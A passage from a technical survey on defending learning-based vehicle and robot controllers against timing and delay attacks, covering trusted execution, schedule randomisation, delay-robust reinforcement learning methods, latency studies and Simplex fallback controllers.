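How well this protects learning depends on the attacker. If the attacker can delay tasks in Linux but can't change their memory, the learner's checks still work, so a late reward either reaches the right transition or counts as missing. An attacker who controls Linux completely can switch off the checks or write a bad policy into memory. The safety controller may still keep the car on the track in that case, but the learned policy can't be trusted.

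Moving the reward computation into the secure world prevents this second attacker from falsifying the rewards. How hard this is depends on the reward. A reward based on distance from the centre of the lane would require a camera driver, a lane detector and probably a graphics processor in the secure world. The reward in Kendall and colleagues' car needed only the speed and a signal from the safety driver, which a short program could read through two simple device drivers. An engineer who wants a protected reward therefore has a good reason to choose a simple one.

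Linux could still ignore these rewards during training. But the secure world would have a reliable record of how well the car drives, and could return to an older policy if the rewards fell.

Protecting the updates themselves would require isolating training as well, which is much harder. The secure world would have to hold the whole replay buffer, and the engineer would have to trust a large machine-learning library. The more code the secure world contains, the more likely an attacker is to find a flaw there. Training also has no fixed execution time, so it is poorly suited to running alongside a safety controller.

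For a car that learns as it drives, the best compromise is probably to isolate capture, labelling, the safety controller and a simple reward, and to treat the learned policy as untrusted. This judgement is based on the designs rather than on experiments. RT-TEE and Ringmaster protect conventional controllers, and nobody appears to have trained a reinforcement learning agent inside either.

### Graphics processors

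RT-TEE protects tasks on the main processor, but a graphics processor has its own scheduler. That scheduler has no information about which of the main processor's tasks are urgent, and it normally can't interrupt a job that has started. *Secure and Timely GPU Execution in Cyber-physical Systems* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2023) presents AvaGPU, a system that addresses both problems.

AvaGPU gives each job on the graphics processor the priority of the task that submitted it, and secure jobs go first while the secure world is running. A special compiler adds regular checks to every job, so that the job can save its state and stop when a more urgent one arrives. AvaGPU accepts only signed jobs, which prevents an attacker from removing the checks before the job runs. An attacker might still exploit a bug to skip them during the run, so a timer tests whether each secure job is making progress. If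 it isn't, AvaGPU ends the job that hasn't stopped and suspends the other untrusted jobs until the secure one has finished.

Wang and colleagues tested two attacks on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin. In the first, the attacker lowered the graphics processor's frequency from 1.3 gigahertz to 115 megahertz. In the second, five untrusted jobs would not stop. The table gives average execution times in milliseconds.

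| Task | Attack | Deadline | No attack | Attack | Attack with AvaGPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | low frequency | 50 | 10.6 | 56.2 | 12.3 |
| Image classification | low frequency | 50 | 1.6 | 38.9 | 1.9 |
| 3D detection and tracking in Autoware | jobs that won't stop | 250 | 48.5 | 338.8 | 56.7 |

Without AvaGPU, the low frequency caused tasks to miss 85 percent of their deadlines. With it, the tasks met their deadlines under both attacks. AvaGPU adds 7,301 lines of trusted code, compared with 46,000 in the complete graphics driver.

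The protection slowed jobs on the graphics processor by about 16 percent on average. In the three-task example, the same slowdown in inference would use up nearly two thirds of the half millisecond of slack, even without an attack.

These results cover perception, not training. AvaGPU could in principle suspend a training batch so that inference can run, which would solve the problem of long batches. But it needs the source code of every job, so it couldn't add its checks to libraries that come only in compiled form. It also assumes that the engineer knows the worst-case execution times of the critical tasks, and it excludes attacks that use inputs that take a lot of computation. The prototype covers graphics processors that share memory with the main processor. How well a learner would train while AvaGPU keeps suspending it is unknown.

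### What a regular schedule gives away

A protected scheduler that keeps strictly to its plan is also easy to predict. In the three-task example, the schedule repeats every 60 milliseconds. An untrusted program with low priority can record when it starts, when it finishes and when other tasks interrupt it. From enough of these times, it can calculate when an important task will run next.

Sain and colleagues study how an attacker could use this knowledge against a controller. After the controller computes a command, the command waits in memory until another task sends it to the motor. A compromised task that runs during this wait can overwrite the command. This attack changes data rather than timing, but the same knowledge would help a delay attacker, who could create competing memory traffic only during inference and attract less attention the rest of the time.

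Logical execution time can make the window longer, because a finished command waits in memory until its output is due. That memory therefore needs protection.

### Adding delays on purpose

Sain and colleagues' defence, SecureRT, shifts the controller's runs so that fewer untrusted tasks fall into the window. It has four steps.

1. Response-time analysis gives the longest delay that still lets every task meet its deadline. In one example, a controller needs 3 milliseconds in every 10 and may have to wait 1 millisecond for a more urgent task. It can start up to 6 milliseconds late.
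2. A second calculation limits the loss of control quality to 5 percent, for a controller designed with the delay in mind. In the same example, this lowers the longest delay to 3 milliseconds.
3. An optimisation program chooses a delay for each run in the repeating pattern, so that untrusted tasks overlap as little as possible with the windows.
4. The car uses its normal schedule until a detector notices that the car isn't moving as its model predicts. The scheduler then applies the stored delays until the system resets.

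The main experiment ran six tasks on a Raspberry Pi 4 restricted to one core. Three were car controllers, and the attack targeted the one that keeps the car on its planned path, which ran every 20 milliseconds. SecureRT delayed this controller's runs by 0, 5 or 8 milliseconds in a pattern that repeated every 200 milliseconds. This reduced the overlap between windows and untrusted tasks by 60 percent, from 45 to 18 milliseconds per pattern.

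Sain and colleagues then simulated three seconds of driving with an attacker who overwrote commands. Without a defence, the car left its planned path. Random delays didn't prevent this, because some attacks still succeeded and the delays were set without regard to control quality. With SecureRT, the controller stayed close to its normal performance.

SecureRT assumes that the attacker can't control the scheduler, so it complements RT-TEE but can't replace it. It also responds only after a detector finds abnormal motion. An attacker who only delays rewards doesn't disturb the car's motion at first, so the detector wouldn't trigger while the policy got worse.

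The timing analysis by Sain and colleagues also has a gap. For tasks with lower priority than the controller, it subtracts the controller's delay from the time in which the controller can interrupt them. This works in the main experiment, where such tasks always become ready at a moment when the controller was originally due, but it doesn't work in general. If a controller due every 20 milliseconds always starts 10 milliseconds late, one run starts at 50 milliseconds. A task with a period of 50 milliseconds also becomes ready then and has to wait, but the formula counts no interruption if that task finishes within 10 milliseconds. An engineer should instead use the standard analysis for tasks with varying start times.

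### Shuffling, blocking or delaying

Schedule randomisation, an older defence, shuffles the order or start times of tasks within the spare time. This makes the schedule harder to predict, but Sain and colleagues cite findings that shuffling without regard to the attack can leave critical tasks more exposed. Shuffling also makes the processor switch tasks more often, and tasks can miss their deadlines if the random delays have no firm upper limit.

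Temporal isolation instead blocks untrusted tasks while the window is open. Sain and colleagues object that this wastes processor time, but they didn't include it in their experiment. Judging by their figures, it seems feasible for the path controller but not for the cruise controller. The path controller's window lasts 5 milliseconds in every 20, and the six tasks need little enough processor time that untrusted tasks could be blocked throughout it. This would remove the overlap completely, whereas SecureRT leaves 18 milliseconds. The cruise controller runs for 2 milliseconds in every 10 and has a window of 8, so blocking would leave no time for untrusted tasks.

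Deliberate delays cause a further problem for a learner if they affect sensing, because they make the timing of the data less regular and so distort speed estimates. The scheduler should therefore delay only tasks that run after the sensor capture, or the learner should use the actual capture times.

If the secure world holds the finished command and sends it to the motor itself, as RT-TEE's protected drivers allow, an untrusted task can't overwrite the command even if it knows the schedule. An attacker could then use the schedule mainly to time competing memory traffic, and limiting each core's memory use can reduce that traffic.

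## Learning and acting safely under a bounded delay

Deadlines, trusted clocks and protected schedulers can keep delays below a limit but can't eliminate them. A camera image still takes time to reach the policy, and a command takes time to reach the steering motor. The agent therefore has to act well on slightly old information, and a simpler controller has to take over if the delay exceeds the limit.

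### Adding recent actions to the state

Suppose every measurement on the test car arrives three steps late. At step 40, the agent sees where the car was at step 37. That isn't enough to choose a steering command, because the car has since carried out three more commands. But the agent knows what those commands were, so it can add them to its state:

> x₄₀ = (s₃₇, a₃₇, a₃₈, a₃₉)

This augmented state turns a problem with a constant, known delay back into an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard algorithms can solve. The best policy for the augmented problem is also the best for the delayed one.

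The drawback is that the number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay. With S states, A actions and a delay of d steps, there are S × Aᵈ of them. With 4 actions and a delay of 3 steps, a table of 1,000 states grows 4³ = 64-fold, to 64,000. With the test car's three steering commands and a delay of eight steps, it grows 6,561-fold. A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for every state, but it still needs more experience.

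Belief projection-based Q-learning (BPQL) reduces this burden. It uses the augmented state only to choose actions and estimates their value from the original state. It can do this because training happens later, when the missing measurements have arrived.

No method can make up for a delay when the right action depends on information that doesn't exist yet. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* illustrates this with an agent that earns a point for naming the visible face of a coin. The agent is always right without a delay, but with a delay of one step it has to name the result of the next flip, so it is right half the time. In a fully predictable simulator, a perfect agent would lose nothing to the delay, so the paper's tests add random noise to the actions.

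The harm from a delay can also increase suddenly. In the paper's experiments training BPQL to make a simulated humanoid walk, with 2.5 percent noise, the score stayed near 5,400 for delays of 3 to 15 steps, then fell to 1,692 at 18 steps and 740 at 24. Each figure seems to come from a single trained policy, so the exact delay at which the score drops is uncertain, but an engineer can't assume that a slightly longer delay does only slightly more harm.

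### Making every delay equally long

Real delays vary, and state augmentation is much harder if the agent doesn't know how old the next measurement will be. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* solves this by waiting. If the longest possible delay is five steps, the agent uses every measurement exactly five steps after its capture, even if it arrived after one:

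> step of use = step of capture + longest possible delay

The agent keeps early arrivals in a short sorted queue, which takes very little computing time and also puts out-of-order measurements back in sequence. Because no delay exceeds the maximum, the next measurement is always there when the agent needs it. This makes the random delay constant, so any method for constant delays will work.

The proof requires only a maximum delay, which a timing guarantee provides, and it holds however the delays vary below that maximum. Suppose the engineer has shown that a measurement on the test car never takes more than 180 milliseconds to reach the policy. With steps of 100 milliseconds, the agent can then assume a delay of two steps, and the state space grows only ninefold.

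The paper combined this agent with BPQL and tested it on six simulated control tasks, with delays drawn at random up to a maximum. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches a standard algorithm without delay.

| Longest delay | Conservative agent | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 10 steps | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 20 steps | 0.48 | 0.37 |

The standard algorithm did about as badly as a random policy when it ignored the delays. As expected from the proof, the conservative agent scored almost the same as BPQL under a constant delay equal to the maximum.

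The agent therefore always assumes the worst-case delay. If most measurements take one step but a few take 20, it acts as if all of them took 20. For such cases, the paper suggests setting a lower cutoff and having the agent reuse its last state when a measurement misses it. But choosing the cutoff requires knowing the distribution of delays, which an attacker can change. The training algorithm also relies on the attribution guarantee, because it stores each reward with the state and action from the step that produced it.

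### Preparing commands for several delays

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* presents a less cautious method called ACDA. The agent doesn't know how long its reply will take to reach the machine, so it sends commands for several possible delays, and a small program on the machine chooses among them.

Suppose the agent on the test car replies to the measurement from step 40 with a table of commands. The first row applies if the reply arrives at step 41, the second if it arrives at step 42, and so on. If the reply arrives at step 43, the program carries out the first command in the third row. If nothing newer arrives at step 44, it continues with the second command in that row. The program discards replies that arrive after a newer one or too late for the last row.

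ACDA doesn't need synchronised clocks because the program measures the whole round trip with its own clock. An attacker therefore can't distort the delay measurement by delaying synchronisation messages.

To fill in the third row, the agent must predict where the car will be at step 43. That depends on commands from earlier replies, some of which are still on their way. ACDA assumes those replies will take as long as the current one. This works well if delays change slowly, but the assumption is wrong when a delay suddenly jumps.

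The paper tested ACDA on five simulated robots with three artificial delay patterns and two recorded on university WiFi networks. In a busy library, with 8-millisecond steps, the median round trip took one step and 99 percent took at most 16, but the longest took 49. A method that waits for the worst case would have to act 49 steps late. The paper instead let the constant-delay methods assume 16 steps. ACDA still scored 8,369 with a two-legged running robot on the library network, compared with 4,159 for the better of the two main constant-delay methods.

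ACDA came first in 14 of the 15 main comparisons. When the constant-delay methods could also assume shorter delays, even though that assumption was sometimes wrong, ACDA was still best in 15 of 25 comparisons. Its advantage is clear for ordinary networks, but it comes from a regularity in the delays that an attacker could disrupt.

### What latency does to robots

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are large and can take a tenth of a second or more to respond. In *VLALAGBENCH*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this delay matters when objects move. They tested three models, mainly in simulation, with 200 attempts for each success rate, and checked their findings on real robots.

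When objects were nearly stationary, a latency of 200 milliseconds changed success rates by only a few percentage points. When they moved at 0.1 metres a second, a latency of 100 milliseconds cut one model's success rate from 71.5 to 40.5 percent at setting a bowl down on a moving plate, and from 86.5 to 74.0 percent at grasping a moving bowl.

Wen and colleagues trace the losses to two causes. The first is stale observations. In 200 milliseconds the plate moves

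> 0.1 m/s × 0.2 s = 0.02 m

which is two centimetres, when the bowl has to land within three centimetres of the right place. The second cause is that many robots stop moving while the model computes. These pauses slowed one model's approach to a moving basket by 34 percent.

A robot can avoid the pauses by carrying out earlier commands while it computes new ones. At a latency of 200 milliseconds, this raised the same model's success at dropping an object into the moving basket from 48.5 to 81.5 percent. Another model improved only from 30 to 32 percent, so the benefit depends on the policy.

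Wen and colleagues also found that latency affects success much as faster-moving objects do. They multiply the object's speed by

> 1 + a × (added staleness / normal staleness) + b × (paused steps / executed steps)

where a and b describe how sensitive a policy is on a given task. For the bowl and the plate, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. At 200 milliseconds, the average staleness rises from two control steps to six, and the robot pauses for four steps after every five it executes. The factor is then about 1.9, so the plate might as well be moving almost twice as fast. Across all four tasks, this formula predicted the model's success with a typical error of 5.7 percent.

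These models learned by imitating demonstrations, whereas Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act While Waiting*, studied reinforcement learning under the same kind of latency. In their setup, a small learned policy adjusts the random input from which a large model generates the robot's movements. The large model has to start computing before the robot finishes its current movements, so an ordinary learner acts on an outdated state.

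The ARLI method adds to the state the list of movements that the robot will carry out in the meantime, which is state augmentation again, and a newer observation, taken while the large model is still computing. On the real robot, the large model started ten control steps before the robot needed its output, and the small policy ran three steps after the large model started, so its observation was 50 milliseconds newer.

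The two-armed robot learned to plug in a power connector, put a shoe into a narrow bag and place a bag upright. Its success rate on all three tasks rose from about 40 percent to nearly 100 percent within 100 to 125 episodes. Learners without the additions struggled to reach 80 percent on two of the tasks in that time, and took nearly twice as long on the third. The list of movements alone was enough for two tasks, but learning to place the bag also required the newer observation.

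This is good evidence that a physical robot can learn despite a delay of about 170 milliseconds. But the delay was fixed, and Zhu and colleagues knew its length. No robot in either study faced an attacker.

### Random delays and chosen ones

A learner that copes with random delays may still fail against chosen ones. Suppose a run on the test track lasts 200 steps, and a late measurement makes the car leave its lane only at four of them, at the entrance to a bend. If two measurements at random steps are late, the chance that at least one of them matters is

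> 1 − (196/200 × 195/199) ≈ 0.04

An attacker who can anticipate a bend in the road needs to delay only one measurement, which is consistent with the difference in effect between chosen and random delays in Xiong and Chang's driving tests.

An attacker can also produce delays that did not occur in the agent's training. ACDA's evaluation used the same delay pattern for training and testing, and its basic model assumes that delays don't depend on what the agent sends. An attacker could suddenly increase delays whenever a wrong guess would do the most harm.

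The conservative agent doesn't have this weakness. As long as the attacker can't delay a measurement beyond the maximum, the agent uses each one at the same moment whatever the attacker does, so its inputs don't change. This requires step numbers and a clock that the attacker can't alter. The motor controller also has to hold early commands until a fixed time, or the attacker can vary when they take effect. The argument follows from the proof, but nobody appears to have tested it against an attacker.

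*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger of delays beyond the maximum, using an attacker that learns. The study simulated a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a small quadrotor. The main defender was a conventional linear controller, and each machine also had three controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker could block control updates, which left the motor running on its last command. This is strictly a denial-of-service attack because the blocked updates never arrive, but the machine runs on an old command just as it would in a delay attack.

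The learned attacker made every controller fail in every test episode. On average, it needed to block updates for a total of only 0.3 to 1.2 seconds (0.76 to 1.14 seconds against the conventional controller). Interruptions in a fixed, regular pattern made the conventional controller fail in 3 percent of pendulum episodes and in none of the episodes with the pole on the cart, so a test using only these interruptions would have made that controller look safe.

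A car on a straight road can tolerate more delay than these machines, which fall over or drift away without constant control. However, the test car travels 12 metres in 1.2 seconds.

Haroon and colleagues also derive a limit that helps the defender. Let r₀ be the machine's starting distance from balance, r₁ the distance at which it becomes unsafe, and G the largest factor by which the distance can grow in one step without a fresh command. The number of blocked steps N that an attacker needs is at least

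> N ≥ log(r₁/r₀) / log G

For the pendulum, the unsafe distance is about 5.2 times the average starting distance and G is 1.22, so the attacker must block at least nine steps, or 0.45 seconds. The minimum is 0.12 seconds for the pole and 0.20 seconds for the quadrotor. An engineer can calculate these figures before testing and compare them with the longest interruption that the timing guarantees allow. But the formula uses a simplified linear model. N also counts all blocked steps together, so limiting the length of each interruption doesn't rule out harm from several.

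### A simple controller in reserve

Any bound can fail, so the car needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the learned policy. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Sha (2001) described for control software in general in *Using simplicity to control complexity*. It combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). Slides on *using simplicity to control complexity* give the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the older 747's.

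*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the design to deep learning and defines its three parts:

- A high-performance controller, here the learned policy, normally drives but comes with no guarantee of safety.
- A safe controller is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- A monitor decides which of the two is in control.

In a recent application, Haroon and colleagues trained controllers by reinforcement learning. At each decision, a monitor used a simple model to predict the machine's next state. If the predicted state was outside the safe region, a conventional controller replaced the learned command. The agent also lost reward each time, which gave it an incentive to stay within the region.

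This backup didn't save any of the machines, because its commands had to pass through the channel the attacker was blocking. The monitor and the safe controller therefore belong on the motor's side of any link that an attacker can delay, preferably isolated in the way the previous section describes for safety controllers.

Fallback controllers also need data that won't be delayed by whatever delays the policy's data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of the same component can share faults, which is why Simplex relies on different algorithms or sensors. A fallback that brakes in a straight line needs little more than the wheel speed, but one that keeps the car in its lane on a bend also needs some way to find the lane.

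The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that the part of this region that engineers can certify limits how freely the learned controller may act. If that part is too small, the monitor interrupts safe driving. Jäger and colleagues therefore choose among several safe controllers and calculate the region for the current situation. Their system kept a robot safe when they injected faults and when the high-performance controller had learned by imitation.

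### From detection delay to distance

With late data, the monitor must consider where the car could be by now, not just where the last measurement put it. Suppose the test car is heading for a barrier at 10 metres a second. Let T be the time the monitor may take to notice a problem, B the time the brakes take to respond, and a the deceleration. The distance the car needs is

> v (T + B) + v² / (2a)

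The monitor accepts measurements up to 100 milliseconds old and checks them every 100 milliseconds, so T is 0.2 seconds. The brakes take another 0.1 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car travels 3 metres before it starts to slow down and 10 metres while braking. The monitor may therefore leave the policy in control only while the latest measurement shows the barrier more than 13 metres away.

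| Detection delay | Distance before braking | Distance to a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 3 m | 13 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m | 16 m |
| 1.0 s | 11 m | 21 m |

If the engineer plans for a detection delay of 0.2 seconds but an attacker stretches it to 0.5 seconds, the car starts braking 3 metres too late and hits the barrier at about 5.5 metres a second.

The monitor can prevent this by switching to the safe controller immediately whenever it has no measurement younger than 100 milliseconds at a check. The detection delay then stays below 0.2 seconds whatever the attacker holds back, as long as the monitor runs on time and can trust its clock and the capture times.

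An attacker could still use short interruptions to make control switch back and forth. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), control returns to the adaptive controller only when the system is safe and stable. Under a delay attack, the monitor should also require that measurement delays have stayed within the bound for some time, or that the car has stopped.

### Pausing the learner

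When a delay exceeds the bound, the agent should also stop learning, because the augmented state no longer describes what happened. An experiment in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* shows the risk. Two constant-delay methods assumed a delay of two steps, but roughly one measurement in seven took 22 to 24 steps. With the two-legged running robot, both methods reached higher best scores than when they assumed the worst case, but one of them, VDPO, later collapsed during training. The published scores don't show the collapse because they are the best results from any point in training. The experiment doesn't show whether VDPO failed because it learned from mismatched data or because it acted on late data, but in either case the car should be able to return to an older policy.

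A reward delayed beyond the bound should only pause learning, as with missing rewards. A late measurement also affects the next steering command, so the monitor should both pause learning and switch controllers.

While the safe controller drives, the software has to record that controller's commands instead of the policy's, as with the editors' overrides on MSN. If it can't, the learner has to wait to resume learning until the safe controller's commands have dropped out of the augmented state. With a bound of two steps, they drop out two steps after the policy takes over again.
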